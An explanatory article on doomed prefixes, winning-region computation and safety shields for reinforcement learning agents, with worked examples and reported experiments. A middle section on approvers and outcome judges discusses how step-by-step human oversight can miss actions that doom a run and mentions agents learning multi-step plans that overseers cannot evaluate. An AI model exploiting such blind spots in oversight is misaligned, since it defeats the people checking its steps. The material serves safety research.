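# Doomed prefixes and the winning-region test in shielded reinforcement learning

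## What is a doomed prefix?

A doomed prefix is a record of an agent's behaviour in which nothing has gone wrong so far, but after which no way of acting can guarantee that nothing will go wrong later. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to check whether a system meets its requirements. In shielded reinforcement learning, a component called a shield blocks any action that might leave a learning agent in such a position. "Doomed" is an informal word, but the idea can be defined exactly using a few terms from reinforcement learning and an account of safety from the 1980s.

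### Agents, environments and histories

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a chess program, or the software that drives a car. The environment is everything the agent acts on but does not control. The environment is always in some state, which for the car includes its position, its speed, and the condition of the road. An action is one of the moves available to the agent in that state. After each action the environment passes to a new state, which may depend partly on chance or other people. The sequence of states and actions so far is the history. Computer scientists also call it a prefix, because it is the first part of a run that is still going.

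Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. This total is usually the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe a balance at the core of the method between exploring, which means trying new actions to gather information, and exploiting the actions that have earned the most reward so far. Exploration creates a safety problem because an agent that learns only from its own experience has to take a dangerous action, such as driving off a cliff, at least once before it learns to avoid it.

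### Safety properties and bad prefixes

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave "safety" a narrow meaning that the field still uses. The paper models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy a requirement. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a system must serve requests in the order they arrive.

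A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing. No finite history can violate one, because the good thing may still happen. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Kupferman and Vardi (2010) define a bad prefix in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*. Let L be the set of allowed infinite runs. A finite history x is a bad prefix for L if, for every infinite continuation y, the combined run x·y lies outside L. For example, suppose runs are made of the digits 0 and 1, and only the run of all 0s and the run of all 1s are allowed. Any history that contains both digits is then a bad prefix, and so is every longer history that begins with it.

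Under this definition, a bad prefix is a history in which the safety property is already broken or must be broken later, whatever follows. For example, Kupferman and Vardi give a formula that requires, at every step, either that p holds or that q is both true and false at the next step. A single state without p is already a bad prefix, because no next state can satisfy the contradictory requirement on q.

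### From bad to doomed

A history is bad only if every possible continuation violates the specification, including continuations that depend on luck and those the agent cannot bring about. A history that is not bad can therefore still leave the agent with no reliable way to avoid a violation.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate this with a car heading towards a cliff. The controller has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything abnormal such as a fall. It has to avoid every state from which it can no longer keep the car from going over.

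Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, and in each one-second step the controller can either brake or hold the speed. On the worst road it might meet, braking slows the car by 4 metres per second every second, and it needs 50 metres to stop. On the best road, braking slows it by 8, and it needs 25. With 60 metres left, braking works on any road. If the controller holds the speed for one more second, 40 metres are left. The car is still on the road and all its instruments show normal readings. It would stop with 15 metres to spare on the best road, but it may be on the worst, so no policy can now guarantee that it stops in time.

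That history is a doomed prefix because it contains no violation yet, but no strategy can guarantee avoiding one. (A strategy is like a policy, except that it may depend on the whole history.) After a bad prefix, every continuation breaks the property, whereas after a doomed prefix, whatever strategy the agent adopts, some possible behaviour of the environment breaks it. In the example, harm is certain only once fewer than 25 metres remain, and between 25 and 50 metres it depends on the road.

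### Four levels of trouble

The same distinction arises when monitoring a running system and deciding when to raise an alarm. The standard alarm goes off at a bad prefix. In *Monitoring Realizability*, Ehlers and Finkbeiner object that this is too optimistic, because it assumes that if some good future exists, that future will occur. An alarm that goes off whenever a violation is possible would be too pessimistic to be useful, because for most requirements a violation is possible from the first step, so the alarm would never stop. Ehlers and Finkbeiner instead separate what the system controls from what the environment controls and treat the two as players in a game, which gives four levels.

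| Level | Which continuations remain | Who can force the result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | All of them break the requirement | Nobody can rescue the run |
| Unrealizable | Some satisfy it | The environment can force a violation |
| Realizable | Some break it | The system can force satisfaction |
| Fulfilled | All of them satisfy it | Nobody can spoil the run |

A doomed prefix is a history at the "unrealizable" level. Ehlers and Finkbeiner also show that after any finite history, either the system has a strategy that ensures the requirement or the environment has one that defeats it, because games of this kind always have a winner. Determining which side has the strategy can take a long time. For requirements in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time), the worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement.

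Ehlers and Finkbeiner's running example is a controller for a car's ignition. It must charge a coil before it emits a spark, it may start charging only when an ignition request comes in, and it must eventually answer each request with a spark. Suppose a request comes and the controller fails to charge the coil in the next step. No rule is broken yet, but if the driver never makes another request, the controller will never again be allowed to charge the coil, and the spark will never come. The history has therefore changed from realizable to unrealizable. In their sample run, the driver does make another request, the controller charges the coil, and the history becomes realizable again. Later the controller emits a spark out of turn, a violation that nothing the driver does can repair.

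Strictly, "eventually" makes the ignition requirement partly a liveness property. Kupferman points out in *Variations on Safety* that designers can often put a fixed time limit on such a requirement, which makes it a safety property. Ehlers and Finkbeiner split their unrealizable level in two, according to whether the environment can force the violation within finitely many steps. This affects how urgently to respond. A pilot whose flight control system is in the finite case might make an emergency landing, while in the infinite case it may be wiser to fly on and report the fault after landing normally. With a pure safety property, only the finite case can arise, because every violation shows up after finitely many steps, though the number may be large.

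### Systems that answer to an environment

The older definitions of safety do not distinguish between the signals a system sends and those it receives. Kupferman describes these definitions as suited to closed systems, which do not interact with anything outside themselves. A learning agent is an open system, and Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) introduced a wider notion for open systems, called reactive safety. A requirement is a reactive safety property if every failure to meet it begins with a finite history after which no system could guarantee meeting it. Reactive safety properties include every ordinary safety property and some requirements that are not ordinary safety properties.

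They explain it with a coffee machine. When a user presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at once or brew coffee at some point. When a user presses the emergency button, the machine must stop brewing for good. Suppose the machine gives no failure signal and leaves the coffee for later. It has broken neither rule, and it can still satisfy both if the user waits. But if the user presses the emergency button first, the machine must both brew the coffee and never brew again, which is impossible. Leaving the request open was a mistake even if nobody ever presses the emergency button.

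Kupferman gives the general definition for open systems. A history u is a system bad prefix if, after u, the system has no strategy that ensures an allowed run. Her survey draws here on *Environment-friendly safety* (Kupferman and Weiner, 2013), which studies how to detect such histories and how to approximate them by simpler means. In that paper, staying safe means staying in a region where every state is allowed and the environment cannot force the system out, and the second condition is the one that matters for doomed prefixes.

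An extension of an ordinary bad prefix is always bad, but an extension of a system bad prefix need not be. Kupferman gives the example of a requirement that the environment fix every error in the step after it occurs, and that errors stop at some point. Once the system makes an error, the environment can defeat the requirement by not fixing it, so the history is a system bad prefix. If the environment does fix the error, the system can again ensure the requirement by making no more errors. "Doomed" must therefore mean only that safety cannot be guaranteed, since harm may still be avoided.

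The other result is about tightening a requirement L by also ruling out every run that passes through a system bad prefix. The tighter requirement differs from L, since in the example it forbids all errors, including those that the environment would have fixed. Yet Kupferman shows that exactly the same systems satisfy both. A system that has to satisfy L against every possible environment can never enter a doomed history, so forbidding doomed histories excludes no correct system. It does exclude systems that rely on a favorable environment. A driver who knows that the road is usually dry may feel that a shield brakes too early, and the theorem doesn't address that complaint, because it assumes that any road in the model may turn up.

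Other authors use "doomed" in a stronger sense. *Doomed program points* (Hoenicke, Leino and colleagues, 2010) calls a piece of a program doomed if running it will inevitably fail, whatever state it starts in. *Avoid One's Doom* (Aguirre-Samboní, Haar and colleagues, 2022) studies models of ecosystems and cells, and looks for "cliff-edges", the points after which every possible development ends in a fatal region. In both definitions failure is certain, and neither involves an opponent who might or might not take advantage of the situation. The weaker sense is the one that fits an agent in an unpredictable world.

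### Why a list of forbidden actions is not enough

A list of forbidden actions can rule out actions that are always wrong, but it doesn't work for doomed prefixes, because the action that creates one is usually harmless in other situations. If a car is 80 metres from the cliff, holding its speed for a second leaves 60 metres, and it can still stop on any road. If it is 60 metres away, the same action leaves 40 metres and dooms the history. If holding speed were forbidden everywhere, the car could only brake. The ignition controller must leave the coil uncharged before a request, but doing so right after one is fatal, so a rule that always requires or always forbids that action is wrong in one of the two situations.

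Forbidding the harmful result does not help either, because with 20 metres left the controller has no action that obeys the rule "Do not drive off the cliff".

One could add conditions to the list, such as the correct one for the invented car, that at 20 metres per second it may not hold its speed within 70 metres of an edge. With the right condition for every state, the list of actions effectively becomes a map of the states from which safety can still be guaranteed. Those states are the winning region that a shield uses.

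### Approvers and outcome judges

When nobody has such a map, a person may have to check the agent's steps. An approver is a person who accepts, refuses or scores proposed steps one at a time. An outcome judge is an overseer who judges a step by its observed results. The distinction matters in *MONA*, a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed at Google DeepMind. The overseer in MONA rewards each action for its expected future usefulness. The reward must not depend on directly observing what the action led to, because agents trained on results can learn multi-step plans that earn high rewards but that no human understands well enough to evaluate.

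Doomed prefixes give a separate reason to distrust judgments based on outcomes. Suppose the controller holds its speed at 60 metres and then brakes. The car stops if the road is dry but goes over if it is wet. Someone who saw only the outcome of one run would find no fault with the step in the first case and condemn it in the second. Yet the step was equally wrong in both cases, because it gave up the guarantee of safety before either outcome occurred. Judging by the outcome also identifies the error too late to save the car.

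So the approver has to look ahead. A shield can refuse a step before anything has happened because it works from a model of what the environment might do. A person's sense of which steps are dangerous most likely comes from past results. Can a person who approves steps one at a time look ahead in the same way without judging outcomes?

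## How does a shield test whether safety can still be guaranteed?

Before the agent takes its first step, an algorithm uses a model of the environment to compute the winning region, W, which is the set of states from which the agent can still guarantee safety. While the agent runs, the shield only has to check whether an action could lead out of W, and block it if so.

The algorithm treats the problem as a safety game. The agent picks actions, the environment picks responses, and the agent wins if the play visits only safe states. A state is safe if it contains no violation, but the environment can force a later violation from some safe states. The algorithm has to find and discard those states.

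### Finding the winning region

The algorithm starts with all the safe states. In each round it keeps a state only if the agent has an action there whose possible next states are all in the current set. It stops when a round removes nothing, and the remaining states form W.

In symbols, let F be the set of safe states, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Then

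W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : there is an action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ}

and W is the first Wᵢ that equals Wᵢ₊₁. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) uses a rule of this form, which keeps a state if the controller has a safe move after which every move of the environment stays in the set.

The agent can guarantee safety from any state that remains in W. Each of these states has an action whose possible results all lie in W, so the agent can always choose an action that keeps it in W, which contains only safe states.

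The agent cannot guarantee safety from any state that the algorithm removes. Suppose the algorithm removes a state in round 5. Whatever the agent does there, the environment can move to a state that is unsafe or was removed in an earlier round. It can repeat this at each step, so it can force an unsafe state within five steps. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the states removed in the first i rounds as those from which the environment can force an unsafe state in at most i steps. A history that has no violation yet but ends in a removed state is therefore a doomed prefix, provided that the state records everything about the past that matters for safety.

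Many tools compute the same W by working backward from the error states. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes the classical algorithm, which starts with the error states, adds every state from which the environment can force the game into them, and takes W to be the remaining states. Könighofer and colleagues call the added states dangerous and illustrate them with a delivery drone on a grid. In one dangerous cell, the drone has not hit anything, but flying north and flying east both allow the wind to push it into a building.

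The algorithm must start with too many states and remove some, because sets smaller than W also pass the test that ends it. The empty set passes because it has no states to remove, and various sets between the empty set and W pass too. Working downwards from F gives the largest set that passes, which mathematicians call the greatest fixpoint.

A set smaller than the winning region W can still guarantee safety. *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (2013) lists the conditions: the set must include every initial state, contain only safe states, and allow the system to force the play to stay inside it. A shield using such a set would be as safe as one using W, but it would block actions unnecessarily.

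The order of moves also matters. In the version above, the agent commits to an action and the environment then picks the result. Many controllers instead read an input first and then respond to it. If δ(s, e, a) is the state that follows input e and action a, the rule becomes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : for every input e there is an action a with δ(s, e, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) uses this form, as do Alshiekh and colleagues, who treat the input as an observation of the environment. The condition is easier to meet in this form because the agent can choose a different action for each input.

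A small machine in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) shows that the order of moves can determine whether the winning region is empty. In the machine's starting state, the system has to produce an output equal to the input. If it fails, the machine moves to a state where the next input alone decides whether a violation follows. A system that reads the input first can copy it and stay in the starting state forever. If the system had to choose its output first, the environment could always choose a different input, and the winning region would be empty.

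### A backup that expires

In a small invented example, an agent maintains a backup that expires when a countdown, starting at 3, reaches 0. The action "renew" resets the countdown to 3 but needs a key. "Wait" lowers it by 1. "Revoke key" also lowers it by 1 and destroys the key, which nobody can reissue. The safety property is that the backup never expires.

There are six safe states, since the countdown can be at 1, 2 or 3 and the agent either has the key or doesn't. In the three states with the key, the agent can always renew, which resets the countdown to 3 and keeps the key. It can renew again from there, so none of the three is ever removed. Without the key, the agent can only let the countdown fall.

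| Round | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Countdown 1, no key | The next step brings the countdown to 0 |
| 2 | Countdown 2, no key | The next step leads to the state removed in round 1 |
| 3 | Countdown 3, no key | The next step leads to the state removed in round 2 |
| 4 | None | The agent can renew in every state that is left |

So W consists of the three states with the key.

Suppose the countdown is at 3 and the agent proposes to revoke the key. That would leave the countdown at 2 with no key, a state outside W, so the shield blocks the action. Revoking the key would cause no immediate harm, but the backup would expire two steps later, and by then no action could save it. Revoking an unused key is often good security practice, so an approver who saw only the proposed step and a healthy backup would have little reason to refuse.

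### A local check and a global computation

The shield blocked the revocation by looking up one state, without simulating the two steps that end in the loss. The look-up is enough only because the algorithm had already traced the consequences of expiry backwards through the whole model.

The same one-step check fails if the shield uses the safe states F instead of W. Countdown 2 without the key is a safe state, so this weaker shield would let the agent revoke the key and then wait until the countdown reached 1. At that point every remaining action would lead to expiry, so the shield could not allow any of them.

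A lookahead search finds only losses within its depth. If the countdown ran from 30, revoking the key at the start would lead to a loss 29 steps later, and a search ten steps deep would miss it. The shield would still need only one look-up. The algorithm would need thirty rounds instead of three to remove the keyless states, but it would run them once, in advance. A person who checks steps one at a time without W or an equivalent has to repeat the search for each step.

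### When the countdown may fall faster

Now suppose that when the agent waits or revokes the key, the environment chooses whether the countdown falls by 1 or 2, and that falling past 0 counts as reaching 0. In round 1, the algorithm removes countdowns 1 and 2 without the key, because a countdown of 2 can now fall straight to 0. In round 2, it removes countdown 3 without the key, and in round 3 nothing changes. W is again the three states with the key, but the shield allows fewer actions in them.

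| Countdown, with the key | Allowed if it falls by 1 | Allowed if it may fall by 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Renew, wait | Renew, wait |
| 2 | Renew, wait | Renew |
| 1 | Renew | Renew |

Waiting at 2 was acceptable before, but the shield now blocks it because one of the two possible results is expiry, which is outside W. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in W.

The order of moves also matters here. If the agent could see the size of the next fall before acting, it could safely wait at 2 whenever that fall would be 1.

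### What the computation costs

If there are finitely many states, the algorithm must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. The number of rounds is therefore at most one more than the number of safe states. A simple implementation re-examines the whole model in every round. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives its running time as O(|V|·|E|), where |V| is the number of states and |E| is the number of transitions.

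A well-known improvement makes the running time linear in the size of the model. For each state, the program counts the actions that have not yet failed. When it removes a state, it checks only the transitions that lead into that state, marks their actions as failed, and lowers the counts. It removes a state as soon as its count reaches zero. The program therefore handles each transition only once.

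Even a linear-time computation can be slow, because the model grows very quickly as variables are added. Each state assigns a value to every variable, so twenty yes-or-no variables give more than a million states. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature and the destination in the delivery drone example. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

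The algorithm may never stop if there are infinitely many states. Suppose the countdown in the backup example could start at any whole number. Round 1 would remove the state with countdown 1 and no key, round 2 would remove the one with countdown 2 and no key, and so on forever, even though every state without the key is lost. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) gives a method that reaches the correct limit in an example where the plain round-by-round calculation runs forever.

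### Older names for the same idea

Supervisory control, a branch of control theory that dates from the 1980s, uses a similar idea. A supervisor switches off some of the events that a machine (the "plant") could produce. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield acts as such a supervisor, with the learning agent as the lower-level controller.

*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) explicitly connects supervisory control to games. The supervisor picks a set of events to permit, and the plant then chooses among them. *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018) solves a safety game in linear time as part of building a supervisor. Supervisory control often also requires that the plant always be able to complete its task. A plain safety shield does not guarantee this, because an agent could satisfy the shield by renewing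 its backup forever and doing nothing else.

In dynamical systems theory, the viability kernel is the set of starting points from which a system can stay within given limits forever. In robotics, a state outside the corresponding safe set is called an inevitable collision state, meaning that the robot will hit something whatever it does, for example because it is moving too fast to stop.

### Shields for hardware

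Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to protect computer hardware. A chip design may be too complex to prove correct, or it may come from another company that keeps the details secret. They proposed attaching a small extra circuit that reads the design's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when necessary to enforce a few critical rules. Building the circuit requires those rules but no knowledge of how the design works.

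One of their examples is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The researchers planted a bug that made the controller switch green directly from the farm road to the highway, but only if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. When this happened, the shield turned both lights red for one step and then went back to copying the controller.

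In this example every safe state is in the winning region, so the shield only has to stop violations that are about to happen. In general, a shield steps in earlier, when the design's output would take the system out of the winning region. It has to do this in the tiny machine described above because, once the system has left the starting state, a violation depends on the next input, and a shield can change outputs but not inputs.

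The design isn't informed when the shield overrides an output, so it carries on as if its own output had gone through. To avoid wrongly counting the design's later outputs as errors, the shield tracks every legal course the design might be following. The shield may change outputs for at most k steps in a row. The synthesis program tries k = 1 first and raises k if no such shield exists.

Tracking all these possibilities is slow, and in the worst case the time to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of states needed to express the rules. In tests on rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may send data, building the shield took 0.1 seconds for a set of rules with 12 states and 242 seconds for one with 18. Three other sets ran for more than an hour without a result. One of those also had only 12 states, but it had seven output signals, while the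 0.1-second set had three.

### A shield for a learning agent

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their shield continues from the action it actually sent to the environment, so it never has to infer the agent's intended action. This avoids the most computationally demanding part of the hardware method.

The construction begins with two automata, which are simple machines that change state as they read the history. The specification automaton keeps track of the rules. For instance, it might record that a valve opened one second ago and must stay open for two more. The other, the environment model, describes how the environment can respond to actions. It reads only coarse labels, such as "the tank is nearly full", not the exact state.

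Each state of the safety game pairs one state from each automaton. The pair records what has happened as well as the current situation, so a test on states can enforce a rule about histories. A pair counts as safe if the specification automaton is in a safe state. It also counts as safe if the environment has already done something the model rules out, because the shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit the model.

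The algorithm then computes W. If g is the current state of the game and l is the latest label, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Each action leads to a single next game state, so the shield tests only one state per action. It doesn't have to list what the environment might do next, because the algorithm put a state in W only if the agent has a safe answer to every label that might come next.

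### The water tank

The main example in the paper is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, or none if it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and levels from 1 to 99 litres are safe in the specification automaton. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

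The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres enter each second and none leave, so the level rises by 6 litres. From 93 it reaches 99, which is still safe, and the agent can then close the valve to stop the rise. From 94 it could reach 100, which is unsafe.

At the low end, the shield blocks the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres. Closing it stops the inflow for three seconds, while up to 1 litre leaves each second. From 4 litres the level can fall to 1, and from 3 it could fall to 0. At 1 litre the agent can open the valve again. At least 1 litre then comes in each second and at most 1 goes out, so the level falls no further. This last step is necessary because a state belongs to W only if the agent can stay safe from there on, not just for the next three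 seconds.

The three-second rule also means that the water level alone doesn't determine which actions are safe. If the valve has already been open for three seconds, the agent may keep it open for another second at 97 litres, because the level can rise only to 99 before the agent closes it. But if the valve is closed, opening it even at 94 litres is unsafe.

The full game for the tank has 602 states, including one that represents all violations and one that represents all departures from the model. Most of the states are in the winning region W. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a state in which the shield must forbid closing the valve because the model allows the level to fall. The tank might not run dry if the valve were closed, since the level could also stay the same for a step, but the shield has to allow for the worse case.

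### Before or after the agent

A shield can go in two places. A preemptive shield comes before the agent's decision and lets the agent choose only from a list of safe actions. Könighofer and colleagues say that this is simple to set up for learning algorithms that already accept a list of forbidden actions, but can be difficult for others.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones. It works even with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, in which case the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe action that isn't on it.

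When a shield replaces an unsafe action, training can either punish the agent for its original choice or give that choice the reward earned by the replacement. The second option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. Without the shield, the agent could take unsafe actions that the shield had been replacing.

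### Why the shield is safe, and why it blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the agent never breaks the specification and always has at least one action available. In their proof, the game starts in W, and every action the shield allows leads to another state in W. By the definition of W, each of those states has a safe action for every label that may come next, so the shield can always allow at least one action. No state in W contains a violation unless the environment has already departed from the model.

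They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. Correctness alone would be easy to achieve. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that a shield could ignore the agent completely and follow a fixed safe policy. A shield that allowed everything would never interfere, but it would generally not be safe.

In the proof of minimal interference, the shield blocks an action only if the environment could afterwards force a violation using behaviour that the model allows. Since the specification is a safety property, the violation would come after finitely many steps. The proof then uses another environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which every finite sequence of events that the model allows has some chance of happening. If the agent took the blocked action there, it would face some chance of a violation whatever it did afterwards.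 Any shield that has to be safe in every environment that fits the model must therefore block the action too.

Even with this proof, a blocked action might have been harmless in the agent's actual environment, which may never produce the worst case that the model allows. A more precise model could rule out that case and let the shield permit more actions, so a shield is "minimal" only for a given model.

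A given model determines which actions to allow. Cano Córdoba cites a classical result that every winnable safety game has exactly one maximally permissive strategy, which allows every action leading to a state in W. This strategy depends only on the current state of the game. The designer of a post-posed shield can choose which safe action replaces an unsafe one, but not when to replace it.

### What happened in the experiments

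Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to avoid hitting walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Building that shield took 2 seconds. In another, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, and building the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. The shielded ones tended to learn faster, partly because they also learned from each blocked action without having an accident.

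The details of the shield affected how well the robot learned. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it submitted three ranked actions and wasn't punished for the unsafe ones. Robots that submitted one action, or that were punished, learned a worse path. On the smaller grid, the researchers also tried large penalties without a shield, and the robot never reached the maximum reward.

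In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so it had to begin turning well before it reached a wall. The shield's only input was whether a wall was less than 60 pixels away and on which side. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

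The third setting was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without affecting the agent's performance. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much faster. Building the tank's shield took less than a second.

These results show that a shield can prevent violations without slowing learning, at least on small problems. They show little about how hard it is to obtain a good model, because all four settings were simulations. The researchers had an exact model of the grids, and in *Seaquest* they read the shield's inputs directly from the simulator.

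Könighofer and colleagues later ran a similar test with two drones. One learned to deliver packages, and in the shield's model, the other was actively trying to hit it. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward but collided along the way, while the shielded drone had no collisions and learned in a fraction of the time. The worst-case assumption made the guarantee independent of how the other drone really behaved, but the researchers warn that it can also make a shield too cautious, because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones.

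## What if safety is only probable, or the state is partly hidden?

A shield that allows an action only if every possible result lies in the winning region W can block every action when outcomes depend on chance. In the backup example, suppose that "renew" fails 1% of the time and that the countdown falls by 1 when it fails. If the agent has the key and the countdown is at 1, renewing may fail and let the backup expire, so the algorithm removes that state in its first round. It removes countdown 2 in the second round and countdown 3 in the third, which leaves W empty. The shield would then block renewing as well as revoking the key, although renewing is much safer.

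Without randomness, every state is either safe or unsafe, but when outcomes are random, every action in a state may be risky, and one may still be far less risky than the rest. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason to measure safety by degrees in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*.

### The best attainable probability of staying safe

A shield that works with probabilities needs a model that supplies them. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, in which P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. The best attainable probability of staying safe is then 1 − β(s). If s is unsafe, β(s) = 1. Otherwise

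β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk of a single action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′)

This is the probability of harm if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible from then on.

A program can approximate β by starting with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applying the first formula repeatedly. In a finite model, W is the set of states where β is 0, so the yes-or-no test is the special case that accepts only actions with no risk.

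Over unlimited time, β is often 1 everywhere. For example, an agent that always tries to renew its backup will eventually fail three times in a row. Jansen and colleagues therefore count only violations within a fixed number of steps. In the backup example, the risks with the countdown at 3 and ten steps to go are as follows.

| Action | Risk over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Renew | About 8 in a million |
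| Wait | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Revoke key | Certain loss |

### The δ-shield

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the least risky one available. Their δ-shield uses a number δ between 0 and 1, and allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

The shield allows only the least risky actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. In the backup example, that leaves only renewing, because waiting is about 13 times as risky. The shield always allows the least risky action, so the agent always has a move.

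Another version of the rule allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least δ times that of the safest action. When harm is rare, this version is much looser, because almost every action has a safety probability close to 1. Even with δ = 0.99, it would let the agent either wait or renew, and would block only revoking the key.

The researchers tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They modelled the ghosts from behaviour observed in small mazes. Leaving the dots out of the safety model cut it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² in one maze. The shield looked ten steps ahead, and the researchers loosened it temporarily whenever the agent stopped making progress. The agent earned 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The results come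 from 300 training games in each setting.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without and with shield | Share of games won without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze. But a game ends only when the player wins or is caught, and even in the smallest maze the ghosts caught the shielded agent in about one game in six. Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three or four ghosts to the ten-step limit, which is too short to keep the agent from being surrounded. The agent can therefore enter a doomed position that the shield cannot detect. Building the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor thread.

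In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. The shield acted only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift completed 16% of its runs with no shield and 71% with eight shielded crossings.

### How small risks add up

Imagine a delivery robot that can drive slowly with no risk, or quickly with a 1% chance of crashing at each step. Its best attainable safety probability is always 1, because it can drive slowly from now on. Driving quickly for one step has a safety probability of 0.99. A shield that uses the safety-probability version of the rule with δ = 0.99 therefore allows it, and will allow it again at the next step, because the robot could still switch to driving slowly. If the robot drives quickly for 100 steps, its chance of avoiding a crash is

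0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Each allowed step preserves at least a fraction δ of the best attainable safety probability, so n steps preserve at least δⁿ. In the robot example, the probability does fall that far. A person who approved each quick step because it carried only a 1% risk would also allow all hundred of the robot's steps.

The risk-based rule of Jansen and colleagues would stop this robot from driving quickly, since slow driving has no risk and any multiple of zero is zero. But the rule has the same weakness when every action carries some risk. With δ = 0.5, the agent may at each step move to a state where the lowest attainable risk is twice as high, so a risk of 1% can grow to 64% in six steps. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for each action assumes the best possible choices afterwards, and that a series of bad choices may well end in a violation.

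They also describe a stricter test, which rates an action by what happens if the agent makes the worst choices later. This test may block every action in some states or leave the agent too little freedom. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) applies worst-case reasoning to the whole shielded system, adjusting the per-step threshold until even the least safe policy that the shield permits meets a safety-probability target for the whole run. No threshold can meet a target higher than the best safety probability attainable from the start.

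A designer can also divide the total risk among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) gives step t a risk budget εₜ and proves that the risk of the whole run is at most ε if the budgets add up to at most ε and a known safe policy already meets that limit from the start. To keep the total at or below 5% over 100 steps, each step could have a budget of 0.05%. In a run with no fixed end, the budgets have to shrink towards zero.

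### A risk allowance for the whole run

Fixed budgets waste some of the permitted risk, because the agent may not need it at the steps that have it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide where to spend it. They add to each state s a number q, the highest risk the agent may still run from there. At the start, q equals p, the limit for the whole run. When the agent takes an action, it also assigns a new allowance q′(s′) to every state that may come next, subject to two conditions:

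Σ P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

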